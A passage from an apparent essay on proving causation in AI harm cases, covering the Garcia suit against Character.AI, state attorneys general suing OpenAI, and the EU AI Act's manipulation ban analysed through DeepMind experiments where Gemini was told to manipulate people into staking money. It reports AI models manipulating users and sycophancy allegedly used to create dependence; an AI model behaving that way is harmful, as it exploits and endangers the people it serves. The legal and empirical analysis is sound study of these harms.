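Some parts of a legal case, such as whether a risk was foreseeable, depend on what a company knew or should have known about its users in general, rather than on what would have happened to one person. In Garcia's lawsuit, the judge held that she had properly alleged a duty of care because releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. If a company's own trial had shown that B made isolated users worse off on average, the company could hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen such harm, even though the trial didn't show which users B would harm.

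In a claim of defective design, a court could likewise find that an app lacked a reasonable safeguard without first deciding what the safeguard would have done for Sewell. The judge treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

A family seeking damages for a death, however, generally still has to connect the defect or carelessness to that death. According to the Garcia order, the maker of a defective component is liable if the defect caused the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims it discusses will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

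Lawsuits by governments can avoid more of the problem. On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states describe harm to individuals, including suicide and delusions, and cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. But a court could decide whether OpenAI had good grounds for calling ChatGPT safe without deciding how any particular user would have fared had they not used it.

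### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act makes the missing comparison part of a legal test. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and the result is, or is reasonably likely to be, significant harm. The techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Tappin notes that a company can break it without intending to.

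Tappin found nothing in the Act or its accompanying guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" means. It could mean using no AI, using a different version of the same AI, or getting information from somewhere else.

Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation show how much this choice matters. In the finance experiments, 62% of the people who talked to the version of Gemini told to manipulate them staked bonus money on their chosen investments. Ignoring sampling error, the formula for the probability of necessity gives the share of those people who would not have staked the money otherwise:

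| Meaning of "otherwise" | Share who staked money | Share of decisions that would have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Reading cards that favoured the same option | 52% | 16% to 77% |
| Talking to Gemini without the instruction to manipulate | 60% | 3% to 65% |

The sums were too small for the result to count as significant harm, but a regulator would face the same difficulty if people had staked their savings. Compared with the cards, Gemini changed at least one decision in six. When the comparator is the other version of Gemini, the minimum is one in 30, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

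The Act bans certain techniques rather than persuasion in general, so its wording seems to favour comparing a chatbot with the same system without those techniques. That would make the ban hard to enforce against a chatbot that is almost as persuasive when it argues honestly. But comparing the chatbot with no AI at all could penalise a company for changing people's minds with good arguments.

A regulator may not need to identify the people whose decisions changed, because the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, and harm need only be reasonably likely. A randomised trial could therefore provide much of the evidence by showing that more people make a harmful decision when the chatbot uses the technique than when it doesn't. Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026, and he thinks the comparator chosen in the first cases may shape what counts as manipulation under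 EU law.
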